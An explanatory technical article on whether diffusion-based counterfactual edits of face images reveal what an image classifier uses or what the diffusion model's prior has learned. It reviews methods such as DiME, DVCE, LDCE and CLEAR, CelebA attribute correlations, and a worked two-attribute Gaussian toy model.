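# Do diffusion counterfactual edits show what the classifier uses, or what the diffusion model has learned?

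## What a diffusion counterfactual is, and the two models behind it

A diffusion counterfactual is an edited copy of a photograph, made to find out what would change an image classifier's decision. A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts images into classes such as young or old, smiling or not. If it labels a face "young", a counterfactual towards "old" is the same face altered until the label switches, and the alterations serve as the explanation. Two networks produce the edit together. One is the target classifier, whose decision needs explaining, and the other is a diffusion model, an image generator that keeps the altered face looking like a photograph. The diffusion model has learned from many thousands of pictures what faces look like, including which features tend to occur together. Either network may therefore be the reason a feature changes in the edit.

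### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the approach for automated decisions such as refused loans, before it was applied to images. Hearing that an income of £45,000, instead of the actual £30,000, would have secured the loan helps an applicant more than a description of the millions of numbers inside a network. Such a statement describes only how the network's output depends on some fact about the applicant, not how the network works inside.

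Finding a counterfactual is a search problem. Given a classifier *f*, an input *x* and a desired output *y′*, Wachter and colleagues look for the input *x′* that solves

$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term shrinks to zero as the classifier's output for *x′* approaches the desired output *y′*. The second, *d*, measures how far *x′* is from the original. The search is repeated with a larger weight λ each time, until the output is close enough to *y′*. The result is roughly the smallest change that produces the desired output, or the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different, a phrase Wachter and colleagues borrow from philosophy.

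A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is a minimally changed, realistic version of an image that the classifier assigns to a different, chosen class. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) calls these requirements validity (the target classifier assigns the edited image to the chosen class), closeness (the image stays near the original) and realism (it looks like a real example of the new class). The paper adds diversity, the ability to give several different edits for one image.

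The formula doesn't require counterfactuals to be realistic, so that constraint has to be added, even for a small table of data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4. They fixed this by searching once with race held at 0 and once with it held at 1, then keeping the answer closer to the original student. This kind of fix doesn't work for photographs. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, a common size in work on faces, consists of 49,152 numbers, and nobody can write down a rule for which combinations make a face.

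### Why a plain search fails on images

Without such a rule, the search usually flips the decision with an edit that is useless because a person can't see it. A neural network's gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a slight change would raise the score of the chosen class. Computing the gradient takes little time, and following it flips the decision very quickly by shifting a great many pixels by tiny amounts whose effects add up.

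This is an adversarial example, an input changed to flip the classifier's decision without changing what a person sees in it. Wachter and colleagues observed that adversarial examples are usually defined by the smallest change that alters the class, which is also how counterfactuals are defined. They suggested informally that the problem arises because the search slightly leaves the space of real images, and thought that researchers would have to describe that space better before anyone could rely on counterfactuals for images. An adversarial example does show that the classifier is sensitive to a faint pattern, but nobody can put that pattern into words, so it explains nothing to a human reader.

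Väth and colleagues distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples by whether the edited image has really changed class. On their account, an adversarial "old" face is still a young face that has fooled the classifier, while a counterfactual one is a face that other observers would also call old. This test works well when the classifier is sound but is a bit awkward when it is faulty. If a network calls everybody with glasses old, then adding glasses to a young face gives exactly the explanation one would want, even though no human would call that face old.

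Researchers have tried several ways to keep the search among real images. One is to use a robust classifier, meaning one trained to withstand adversarial changes. *Back to the Feature* (2025) recounts that following the gradient of such a classifier produces changes people can recognise, but this is little help when the classifier under examination is an ordinary one. Another way is to limit the edits to a fixed set, such as swapping in patches from other pictures. The third is to use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic images, and restrict the search to images it can produce.

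*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) includes a comparison that shows how much the generative model contributes. The researchers first ran a gradient search on the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a smaller set of numbers and rebuilds it from them. This produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes, even though the rebuilding step always outputs something picture-like. When they ran a diffusion model on the same compressed code, the changes became visible and meaningful.

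### What a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds random noise to a real image in small steps until only noise remains. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and learns to estimate a slightly less noisy version. Once trained, it can be applied repeatedly, starting from pure noise, to produce an image that was not in the training set. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) were the first to use a diffusion model for counterfactuals, in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*. They trained one on faces with 500 noise steps.

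Such a model is said to have "learned a distribution", meaning that it has learned which images, and which combinations of attributes, are common or rare. This is its generative prior. The model has to learn it to remove noise well. For example, when a face is so noisy that the region around the eyes is a blur, many different faces could have produced that blur, so the network has to fill it in based on what is likely given the rest of the face. Bare eyes are more likely if the face is smooth and round, but glasses become more likely if the cheeks sag and the hairline has receded, because glasses appeared more often with such faces in the training images.

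Jeanneret and colleagues trained their diffusion model on images without labels. It still learns that grey hair and wrinkles go together, because this regularity helps it remove noise.

To edit a photograph, these methods add noise only part of the way, so that the broad structure of the face survives. They then remove the noise while the classifier's gradient pushes each step towards the chosen class, a technique called guidance. The diffusion model's prior suppresses adversarial patterns because they look like noise, which the model is trained to remove. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) uses this filtering effect. According to *FiRe* (2026), diffusion methods have become a major direction in the field because of their strong image priors. But the same prior also contains the information that older people often wear glasses, and there is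 no obvious way to keep the filtering effect while removing that information.

### CelebA and the age example

Most of the work on faces uses CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of some ten thousand celebrities, which Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. A professional labelling company marked every picture for forty yes/no attributes, among them "Young", "Male", "Smiling", "Eyeglasses", "Gray Hair" and "Wearing Lipstick". The labels record how a face looked to an annotator, so "Young" is not a verified age. CelebA has no label for "old", which in these experiments means that "Young" is absent.

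Many of the attributes are correlated. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, computed the correlation between every pair of 39 attributes over all 202,599 images. Lipstick and heavy make-up correlate at 0.80, and lipstick and "Male" at −0.79. An algorithm that grouped the attributes by similarity put "Young" with make-up, lipstick, earrings and wavy hair, and put grey hair, eyeglasses, baldness, double chins and neckties with "Male". Most of the correlations are much weaker than the two for lipstick above. "Young" and lipstick correlate at only 0.25, and being in the same group is weak evidence about any particular pair. Still, an edit that moves a face away from "Young" moves it toward a region of the data where several other attributes, including apparent gender, also differ on average.

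Image generators reproduced such patterns even before diffusion models came into use. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) found that correlations among attributes were very similar in real faces and in faces from a generative adversarial network, an earlier type of generator. Gender, age and eyeglasses were strongly correlated in both sets. In *F?D* (2023), adding eyeglasses to generated faces also made the skin more wrinkled. A 2022 survey, *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks*, describes the reverse case, in which asking for an older face also adds glasses. None of these edits was made to examine a classifier, so the extra changes cannot reflect one.

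Suppose a classifier trained on CelebA to label faces young or old labels a photograph of a dark-haired woman without glasses "young". A diffusion method edits the picture towards "old", giving her wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, and the classifier labels the result "old". This does not by itself show that the classifier judges age by wrinkles, hair colour and glasses. The grey hair alone has three possible sources.

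The grey hair may come from the target classifier. If so, grey hair raises the classifier's score for "old", the gradient pushes the image towards grey hair, and the edit shows something the classifier uses.

A change that accompanies the intended edit may come from the diffusion model rather than the classifier. Suppose the classifier responds to wrinkles but not to hair. Guidance adds wrinkles. At the next step the diffusion model removes noise from a wrinkled face, and its prior makes grey hair more likely on wrinkled faces, so the hair turns grey too.

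The change may also come from an auxiliary model in the method. Ordinary classifiers have noisy gradients, so one well-known method uses those of a second, robust classifier and keeps only the part that roughly agrees with the target classifier. If the second classifier relies on hair colour, that reliance can affect the edit. Farid and colleagues found that this method's edits were "confounded by the auxiliary model", and *Back to the Feature* raises the same concern. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) divides the possible sources slightly differently, into the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's prior and optimisation artefacts, and acknowledges that they are hard to tell apart.

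The sources can also act at once, which is fairly likely on CelebA because the classifier and the diffusion model have usually been trained on the same photographs. Classifiers learn the dataset's correlations too. *Attention IoU* (2025) reports an absolute correlation of 0.88 between trained models' predictions for lipstick and for "Male". So a correlation between two attributes in CelebA doesn't by itself show which network added the second one to an edit.

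### What an auditor can get wrong

Much of the interest in these edits comes from people who want to detect when a classifier relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means. In CelebA, by the counts in *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024), 46% of the faces labelled "blond" have wavy hair, against 29% of the others, and hair colour also correlates with gender. A classifier trained to recognise blond hair can therefore gain some accuracy from cues other than hair colour. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) shows a classifier switching from "blond" to "non-blond" when the edit adds a beard.

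In the age example, glasses are a clearer candidate for a shortcut than grey hair. Many young people wear glasses, so a classifier that treated them as a sign of age would systematically misjudge those people. Grey hair is part of looking old, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on what the label is for.

An auditor who assumes that every change to the edited face reflects the classifier may wrongly report that it treats glasses as evidence of age. Its developers may then spend weeks collecting pictures of young people in glasses to fix a problem the classifier never had. Having heard that diffusion models associate glasses with age, she may just as easily attribute the glasses to the diffusion model and pass a classifier that does rely on them. She may also pass such a classifier because no glasses appeared, even though the edit left them out only because added wrinkles had already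 flipped the label.

Wachter and colleagues warned that an attribute can matter to a decision even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. In their law-school data, the search changed the race of black students but not of white students, even though the same network scored both groups. They did accept that if a counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depends on race. That is reasonable for a table with three columns, because the distance term penalises every needless change and nothing else acts on the inputs. But a diffusion model acts on the whole image in ways that depend on its own training, so a changed attribute doesn't prove that the classifier uses it.

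Jeanneret and colleagues found that their edits from "male" to "female" added heavy make-up and lipstick, and suspected that the classifier mainly relied on these. They may well be right, but the diffusion model had learned from photographs in which lipstick almost never appears with the label "Male", so it could have added the lipstick even if the classifier relied on the jaw. They also report two edits from "female" to "male" in which removing the make-up was enough to flip the label. These are better evidence that the classifier uses make-up, provided that nothing else changed.

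## How the diffusion model and the classifier jointly produce the edit

Most diffusion methods for counterfactuals partially noise an image and then denoise it with guidance, which *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes as the standard "perturb-and-denoise" approach. They differ in how they compute the classifier's guidance at each denoising step and in what else they combine with it. These differences affect how much of the finished edit an auditor can attribute to the classifier.

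### One edit, step by step

Take again the dark-haired woman whom the classifier labels "young", and an edit towards "old". The program first adds noise to her photograph *x*:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here ε is random noise, and α is a number that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The formula gives the noisy image at any step *t* directly, without computing the earlier steps. At an intermediate step the pose, the outline of the head and the large light and dark areas remain, but the skin texture and most of the fine detail are gone.

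The diffusion model takes this noisy picture and outputs a mean μ, its estimate of a slightly less noisy picture, and a spread Σ, which sets how far the next picture may differ from that estimate. The program draws the next picture at random around the mean, and both steps repeat until no noise is left. If the classifier is switched off, the result is a woman who closely resembles the original but isn't quite the same person, because the diffusion model fills in the lost detail from its prior. The difference between the original and this result is the unguided change.

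Guidance moves the mean before each draw:

$$z_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\bigl(\mu(z_t)+\Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla_{z_t}\log p(y\mid z_t),\;\Sigma(z_t)\bigr)$$

The gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the chosen class *y*, here "old", shifts the picture. The next step starts from this shifted picture, so each network works on the other's latest output, which makes their contributions hard to separate afterwards.

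The balance between the classifier and the diffusion model also shifts during the edit. The formula multiplies the gradient by the spread, which is almost zero in the last few steps, so the classifier's push fades there. Jeanneret and colleagues tracked the classifier's probability for the chosen class through their edits. It rose on average but fluctuated a lot between steps, settling only in roughly the last 20 steps. Farid and colleagues found that blobs and shapes change early in an edit and textures change late.

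### The identity behind guidance

The formula for the guided step comes from Bayes' rule, which says that *p(x|y)* equals *p(x) p(y|x) / p(y)*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient with respect to the image *x* removes *p(y)*, which doesn't depend on *x*. What remains is

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)$$

The left side, the gradient of log *p(x|y)*, is the direction in which an image becomes more likely among pictures of old people. On the right, the gradient of log *p(x)* is the direction in which it becomes more likely as a picture of anybody. This term comes from the diffusion model, which has in effect learned it by learning to estimate the noise in a picture, since the gradient is the estimated noise, rescaled and with its sign reversed. The gradient of log *p(y|x)* comes from the classifier.

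The identity is exact if *p(y|x)* is the true probability of the label among the images the diffusion model has learned. A target classifier's output can replace this probability, even though it reflects whatever the classifier learned in training, including its faults. The sum is then the gradient for a new distribution, proportional to *p(x)* times the classifier's probability for "old". In this distribution, a face is common if it is common in the diffusion model's training photographs and the target classifier also classifies it as old. This is roughly what an explanation needs, but it also allows other changes to accompany those the classifier uses.

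Suppose the classifier responds only to wrinkles. Multiplying the diffusion model's probabilities by the classifier's output makes wrinkled faces more common, but among wrinkled faces each hair colour keeps the share it had before. Suppose also, for illustration, that 60% of the wrinkled faces in the training photographs have grey hair and 5% of the smooth ones do. Edits that turn smooth faces into wrinkled ones would push the share with grey hair from 5% towards 60%, even though the classifier does not respond to hair colour. The share would probably stay below 60%, because the noisy picture keeps some trace of the original hair colour.

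The loop only approximates this distribution. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, caution that shifting the mean is valid only if the added terms have low curvature. This is hard to verify when those terms include a classifier and a distance, and they consider the effect on the result unclear. Most methods also multiply the classifier's term by a weight, whereas the identity gives both terms a weight of one.

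### DiME and DVCE

The target classifier was trained on clean photographs, but the pictures inside the loop are noisy. Jeanneret and colleagues explain that the original form of guidance applies a classifier directly to the noisy picture, which works only if the classifier was trained on noisy pictures. Nearly all classifiers under audit would fail this requirement. The first two diffusion methods for explaining ordinary image classifiers, both from 2022, avoided this problem in different ways.

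In DiME, the method of Jeanneret and colleagues, the diffusion model fully denoises a temporary copy of the current picture, without guidance, before each guided step. The classifier then receives the clean face. The edit starts at step 60 of 200, so the first copy takes about 60 denoising steps and each later copy takes one fewer, for a total of roughly 1,800 runs of the diffusion model per explanation. Tracing the gradient back through all those runs would need too much memory, so Jeanneret and colleagues compute the gradient at the clean face and divide it by √α, as though the noisy picture were that face with a fixed amount of noise added.

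At each step, DiME lowers a loss with three parts. The classification part is the negative of the classifier's raw score for the chosen class. The perceptual part, with weight 30, compares the edited face with the original through the internal responses of VGG19, an image-recognition network. The last part is an L1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel differences, with weight 0.05. DiME first gives the classification part a weight of 8 and, if the label doesn't flip, starts again with 10 and then 15. If 15 doesn't work either, the edit counts as a failure.

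Jeanneret and colleagues tested whether using clean images justified the extra computation. On a small validation set of faces, DiME's flip rate, the share of edited images that the target classifier assigns to the chosen class, was 97.9%. When they applied the classifier directly to the noisy images, the flip rate fell to 19.7%, not far above the 8.6% they got with the classifier switched off. A variant that needed less computation reached 70.0%. It took its gradient from the original photograph at every step, ignoring the edits already made.

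DVCE, the method of Augustin and colleagues, estimates the clean picture in one step instead. The diffusion model already estimates the noise at each step, so the program can solve the noising formula for the original picture:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Here ε_θ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. Estimating the clean image this way takes far less computation than DiME's procedure, but the result is blurry at high noise levels because it is roughly an average of all the faces that could have produced the noisy image. *FiRe* warns that errors in such estimates can make the classifier's gradients unstable.

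Augustin and colleagues wanted one set of weights that would work for any classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. They therefore rescale the classifier's gradient and the gradient of the L1 distance to the same length, then combine them with weights of 0.1 and 0.15. They start the edit at step 100 of 200. Because of the rescaling, the classifier's influence on the edit doesn't weaken as the classifier becomes confident, so the image keeps changing after the label has flipped.

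Both methods compute the classifier's gradient on a clean picture that the diffusion model has completed from the noisy one. Early in the edit towards "old", the diffusion model may already have added greying temples that the noisy picture did not determine, and the gradient then gives the changes that would raise the classifier's score for "old" on that face. The identity separates the two terms, but in practice the classifier's term also depends on the diffusion model.

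### The case for a generator without labels

Conditional diffusion models receive a class label or a text description along with the noisy picture, while unconditional ones receive only the picture. DiME and DVCE both use unconditional models. Augustin and colleagues prefer an unconditional model because with such a model "all class-conditional features are introduced by the classifier that we want to explain". They objected to an earlier method built on a conditional generator because the generator's own class information might introduce a bias.

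An unconditional diffusion model is not conditioned on age, so if the edit ages the face more than the unguided change does, the classifier must have started the ageing. But even without labels, the diffusion model has learned which attributes go together, so it can still add grey hair when the classifier's guidance adds wrinkles.

In another example from the same paper, edits towards "tench", a freshwater fish, contained human hands and faces. Augustin and colleagues trace this to the many ImageNet photographs of anglers holding up their catch, from which the classifier learned to associate hands with the fish. Their diffusion model was also trained on ImageNet, without labels, and could have added an angler to a half-formed tench without any help from the classifier. But an earlier method that changes pixels directly, with no generator, produced the same hands and faces for the same classifier,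 which is good evidence that the diffusion model was not their only source. Without that comparison, nothing about the unconditional model would have settled the question.

### Starting noise, classifier weight and closeness

Three settings control the balance between the diffusion model and the classifier, and Jeanneret and colleagues measured the effects of two of them. The table gives the flip rate and the average L1 distance between successful edits and their originals.

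| DiME setting | Flip rate | L1 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Start at step 50 | 92.4% | 0.0406 |
| Start at step 60 (the standard) | 97.9% | 0.0430 |
| Start at step 70 | 99.7% | 0.0479 |
| Classifier weight 8 only | 80.1% | 0.0427 |
| Classifier weight 10 only | 88.0% | 0.0432 |
| Classifier weight 15 only | 97.7% | 0.0446 |

Starting from more noise erases more of the original image, so the diffusion model has to fill in more from its prior, and it leaves more steps at which the classifier can influence the edit. Moving the start from step 50 to step 70 raises the flip rate by seven points and the distance from the original by 18%, but the table can't show how much of that extra distance was needed to flip the classifier's prediction. Augustin and colleagues compared starts at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the noising and judged a half the best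 compromise. For one Siamese cat edited towards "Egyptian cat", the classifier's confidence reached 0.76 when the edit started at a quarter and 0.99 when it started at a half.

Raising the classifier weight gives the classifier more influence over the edit, up to a point. At a weight of 15, almost every label flips, but the images look less realistic. According to Jeanneret and colleagues, too strong a classifier gradient acts as a kind of noise that is unfamiliar to the diffusion model, which therefore can't remove it properly. This leaves artefacts that may happen to match patterns that affect the classifier, and the edit then becomes more like an adversarial example.

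The closeness term limits changes from both the classifier and the diffusion model. It penalises grey hair as much as wrinkles, but if the classifier doesn't use hair, its gradient favours only the wrinkles. A stronger closeness term should therefore reduce the accompanying changes before the necessary ones, but only if the diffusion prior favours grey hair weakly. Augustin and colleagues varied the weight of their L1 term from 0.05 to 0.25. Every value produced recognisable features of the new class, and they chose 0.15 as a compromise between closeness and realism.

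DiME continues to the last step even if the label flips early. A variant that stopped the guidance as soon as the label flipped had almost the same flip rate, 97.3%, but the classifier's average probability for the target class was only 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the full method. So a fair part of a normal DiME edit raises the probability of a class the classifier already predicts. An auditor who wants the smallest change that flips the label would prefer the early stop. The full edit may show more of what the classifier responds to, but also more of what the diffusion model adds.

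Researchers mostly set these values by eye. Farid and colleagues tuned theirs on 10 to 20 examples and chose a closeness weight of 3.3 for faces and 1.2 for flowers. Age is harder to control than a smile. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that the classifier's gradients for a smile are concentrated around the mouth, while those for "Young" are spread over the whole face. They did not test this systematically, but if it is right, the diffusion model can make its own changes in many more places during an age edit.

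### Cone projection

On face images with only two classes, DiME worked without an extra network to clean up the gradients. On ImageNet, with one-step estimates, Augustin and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier's gradients were too noisy to guide the edits. In one example, the classifier labeled a ladybird as a weevil with 0.99 confidence, although the image had hardly changed.

They therefore brought in a robust classifier trained on the same kind of images, whose gradients look more like meaningful features. Using them directly would explain the wrong classifier, so the program limits how far they may point away from those of the target. Picture a cone around the target classifier's gradient that takes in every direction within 30 degrees of it. If the robust classifier's gradient already lies inside the cone, the program uses it unchanged. Otherwise it replaces it with a vector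 on the edge of the cone, in the direction

$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}+\sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}$$

where *v* is the target classifier's gradient and *w*⊥ is the part of the robust classifier's gradient at right angles to it. Any direction less than 90 degrees from *v* raises the target classifier's score, at least for a small enough step, so the edit still makes progress towards flipping the label. Augustin and colleagues tried angles from 1 to 50 degrees. At 15 degrees or less the edits often showed no features of the new class, and from 30 degrees upwards they always did. They stopped at 30 to stay close to the classifier they meant to explain.

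At the edge of the cone, the target classifier's gradient has a share of 0.87 in the direction and the robust classifier's has 0.5, yet Farid and colleagues found that this method's edits were confounded by the auxiliary model. A likely reason is that most of an ordinary classifier's gradient looks like noise, which the diffusion model removes, while the smoother part from the robust classifier stays in the picture. If so, the target's own gradient may stop having a visible effect at an angle much smaller than 30 degrees.

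### Consensus guidance

LDCE, the method of Farid and colleagues, replaces the robust classifier with a check that comes from the diffusion model itself. It uses a conditional model, which can estimate the noise either with a class label or text prompt or without one. Rearranging the Bayes identity gives

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

The difference between the two noise estimates therefore acts as the gradient of a classifier that nobody trained separately, which Farid and colleagues call the implicit classifier. LDCE works on the compressed code of an autoencoder. After adding noise to the code, the program repeats the following at every step:

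1. It estimates the noise twice, once without the label or prompt for the chosen class and once with it.
2. From the estimate without the label it computes a one-step clean picture, and from that the target classifier's gradient and the gradient of the L1 distance.
3. At each location in the code it measures the angle between the target classifier's gradient and the implicit classifier's. Where the angle exceeds a threshold of 45 to 55 degrees, depending on the dataset, it sets the target's gradient to zero.
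4. It rescales what is left, weights it against the distance term and adds the result to the noise estimate made without the label.

For faces, the prompt is "a photo of a … person", with "old", "young", "smiling" or "non-smiling" filled in. Farid and colleagues stress that where the gradients disagree, the filter inserts zeros and nothing from the implicit classifier. Only the target classifier and the unlabelled noise estimate therefore push the edit directly. This is an advantage over the cone projection, which adds a second classifier's gradient.

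But the filter still affects which cues appear in the edit. Where the gradients disagree, the target classifier's gradient may be adversarial noise, or it may reflect a cue that the classifier really uses but the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class. If a classifier judges age partly from a film-like tint in old photographs, and the diffusion model doesn't connect that tint with "old person", the filter would delete that part of the gradient and the edit would never show the tint. Grey hair would pass, because both models associate it with age. A shortcut is most likely to appear in the edit if the diffusion model has learned the same association.

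Farid and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. The edits flipped 98.4% of labels without the filter and 83.1% with the class-label filter, so the filter removed gradients that had been flipping labels. It also made the edits more realistic. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of images lies from real ones, fell from 21.7 to 14.0. We can't tell from these figures how many of the removed gradients were noise and how many reflected real but unshared cues. Farid and colleagues also acknowledge that social biases in a large pretrained diffusion model may show up in the edits and make the explanations misleading.

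### Prompts that steer the generator directly

In LDCE the prompt serves mainly as a filter. It can also do the steering itself, through classifier-free guidance, which replaces the external classifier with the implicit one:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+\eta\,\bigl(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}}\bigr)$$

The subscripts refer to the label or prompt, and η sets its strength. The formula does not depend on the target classifier. With the prompt "a photo of an old person", the diffusion model will make the woman look older in the way it has learned, whatever the classifier responds to. If a method combines such a prompt with the classifier's gradient, her glasses may come from the prompt. If the classifier then labels the result "old", this shows only that something in the picture was sufficient for that label. Augustin and colleagues' argument for an unconditional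 generator applies here.

### What current methods keep

In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) drop the robust classifier because, they argue, it can mislead people into thinking that the explanation comes from the target classifier. But they keep the text prompt. Their diffusion model is a version of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, that they fine-tuned to respond to prompts about faces. It receives a description of the chosen class as it denoises.

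Luu and colleagues' method uses the classifier differently. The program adds light noise to the picture, to step 5 of 50, denoises it with the prompt, and computes the classifier's gradient on the finished picture. It uses the gradient to adjust the compressed code it started from, then repeats the cycle. In a sample of 100 images, every edit had reached the chosen label after about 40 rounds. A heatmap of the region that matters most for the original label limits where the gradient can act. The method removes one source of outside knowledge but keeps another that may be just as strong.

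*DocVCE* (2025), a method for classifiers that sort scanned documents, adopted consensus guidance after direct guidance had mostly produced adversarial examples in preliminary tests. This suggests the problem isn't limited to photographs of animals or faces.

Other recent methods, including *FiRe*, return to using the target classifier alone, whereas LDCE and the text-based methods TiME and PRISM draw on additional conditioning or supervision. *FiRe* also drops the long denoising sequence. It noises the photograph to one fixed level and repeatedly adjusts the noisy image at that level. After each adjustment, a network predicts the clean image in a single step, and the classifier's gradient on that image, together with perceptual and smoothness terms, determines the next adjustment. The classifier's gradient is given less weight as its probability approaches a threshold, and the edit ends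 when the probability reaches it. *FiRe* thus makes DiME's early stop a standard part of the method, which should leave less room for unnecessary changes. The diffusion-like prior remains because the generator produces every clean image.

*MaskDiME* (2026) also needs no additional training and uses the classifier's gradients to choose which regions may change. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network directly outputs the direction from the noisy image towards a clean one. It starts from a mixture of 60% image code and 40% noise. It uses an unconditional generator for faces and a class-conditional generator without its labels for ImageNet, so in both cases the class information comes from the target classifier, as in DVCE.

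They differ from it in how they treat disagreement between the networks. At each step the program compares the classifier's push with the generator's direction. If the two point more than 90 degrees apart, it splits the push into a part directly opposed to the generator's direction and a part at right angles to it. It keeps the right-angle part whole and weakens the opposed part more as the angle grows, removing it entirely at 120 degrees. It also keeps the push from being longer than the generator's step. This is milder than LDCE's filter, which can delete everything the classifier contributes at a location, but it still tilts the balance towards the prior. If a classifier relies on something the generator is removing from the picture at that step, part of that signal disappears from the edit.

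CLEAR also restricts the edit to a region that the target classifier's heatmap marks as important. For age, this region is based on the top 12% of pixels in the heatmap, and the program updates it as the edit proceeds. At the end, the program copies everything outside the region from the original photograph, which removes any accompanying changes there. If the region covers only the skin around the dark-haired woman's eyes, her hair will stay dark. Inside the region, however, the diffusion model can still draw glasses frames next to the wrinkles that the classifier's gradient put there.

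## Why the edited image alone does not show what the classifier uses

In a real edit, nobody can write down what each network contributed to the woman's grey hair. If two numbers replace the photograph, the whole calculation is short enough to follow. The toy model below, including its numbers, was invented for this reference, and no published method uses it.

### A face with two attributes

Describe a face by *x* = (age cues, grey hair), where the age cues are wrinkles, sagging skin and the like. Each number counts standard deviations from the average face, so the dark-haired woman whom the classifier labels "young" might be *x*₀ = (−1, −1). The diffusion model's prior is a Gaussian, a bell curve in two dimensions, centred on the average face with covariance

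$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The ones mean that each attribute has unit variance, and 0.6 is the correlation between them. The classifier's score for "old" is *w*ᵀ*x*, a weighted sum of the two attributes. With *w* = (1, 0) it uses the age cues and ignores hair. The guidance strength is λ and the closeness weight is κ. The edit is the face that maximises

$$-\tfrac12\,x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x\;-\;\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,\|x-x_0\|^2\;+\;\lambda\,w^\top x$$

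The first term is the log-probability of the face under the prior, up to a constant. The second penalises distance from the original, and the third rewards a higher score for "old". Without the distance term, this is the sum derived from Bayes' rule for guidance. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) defines the search for a counterfactual in much the same way, as finding the image from a generative model that maximises the classifier's probability minus a distance from the original. The paper adds that closeness can be expressed as a prior around the original image, which is Gaussian if the distance is Euclidean.

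At the maximum the gradient is zero, so Σ⁻¹*x* + κ(*x* − *x*₀) = λ*w*, and therefore

$$x^*=(\Sigma^{-1}+\kappa I)^{-1}(\kappa x_0+\lambda w)$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. A diffusion model draws its edits at random instead of computing a maximum, but in this model *x*\* is also the average of those draws.

### Unguided and accompanying change

Write *M* for the matrix (Σ⁻¹ + κ*I*)⁻¹. The edit is then κ*Mx*₀ + λ*Mw*, and the prior acts on both parts through *M*. For κ = 1,

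$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.451&0.165\\0.165&0.451\end{pmatrix}$$

If λ = 0, the classifier is switched off and only the first part remains. The woman still moves from (−1, −1) to (−0.62, −0.62), becoming a little older and greyer, because the average face is older and greyer than she is. This unguided change is larger for unusual faces. A young person with grey hair would move from (−1, 1) to (−0.29, 0.29), a change of 0.71 in each attribute instead of 0.38.

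With λ = 4 and *w* = (1, 0), the second part, λ*Mw*, adds 1.80 to the age cues and 0.66 to grey hair. The classifier gives hair no weight, so its guidance acts only along the age axis. The 0.66 is an accompanying change, which the prior adds because grey hair usually goes with age. The finished edit is at (1.19, 0.04), so the woman's hair is 1.04 greyer than in her photograph. Of that, 0.38 is unguided change and 0.66 is accompanying change.

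In a real method, the direction of the classifier's gradient changes between steps, during the denoising that follows each addition of the gradient. *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that the variance in a single denoising step is the same in every direction, so the step adds the gradient without changing its direction. For the denoising that follows, Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, give the formula for an ideal denoiser of Gaussian data. The denoiser splits the picture's deviation from the average into the directions in which the data vary and keeps a fraction *s*/(*s* + σ²) of each part, where *s* is the variance of the data in that direction and σ² is the variance of the noise.

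In the two-attribute model those directions are "older and greyer together", with variance 1.6, and "older but less grey", with variance 0.4. At σ² = 1 the denoiser keeps 62% of a change along the first and 29% of a change along the second. A one-unit push on the age cues alone is an equal mixture of the two, so denoising turns it into 0.45 units of age and 0.16 units of grey hair. These are the entries of *M*, because in this model noising and denoising a picture has the same average effect as a closeness weight of κ = 1/σ². An edit that starts from more noise is therefore like one with a weaker closeness term, and the prior changes its direction more.

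### The same edit from different classifiers

Suppose an auditor sees only the edited face, but knows the guidance settings and has subtracted the unguided change, leaving exactly the guided change (1.80, 0.66). Each row of the table gives a prior and a classifier that would produce this change, with κ = 1 and λ = 4 in every row.

| Correlation of age cues and grey hair in the prior | Classifier's weight on age cues | Classifier's weight on grey hair |
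|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0 |
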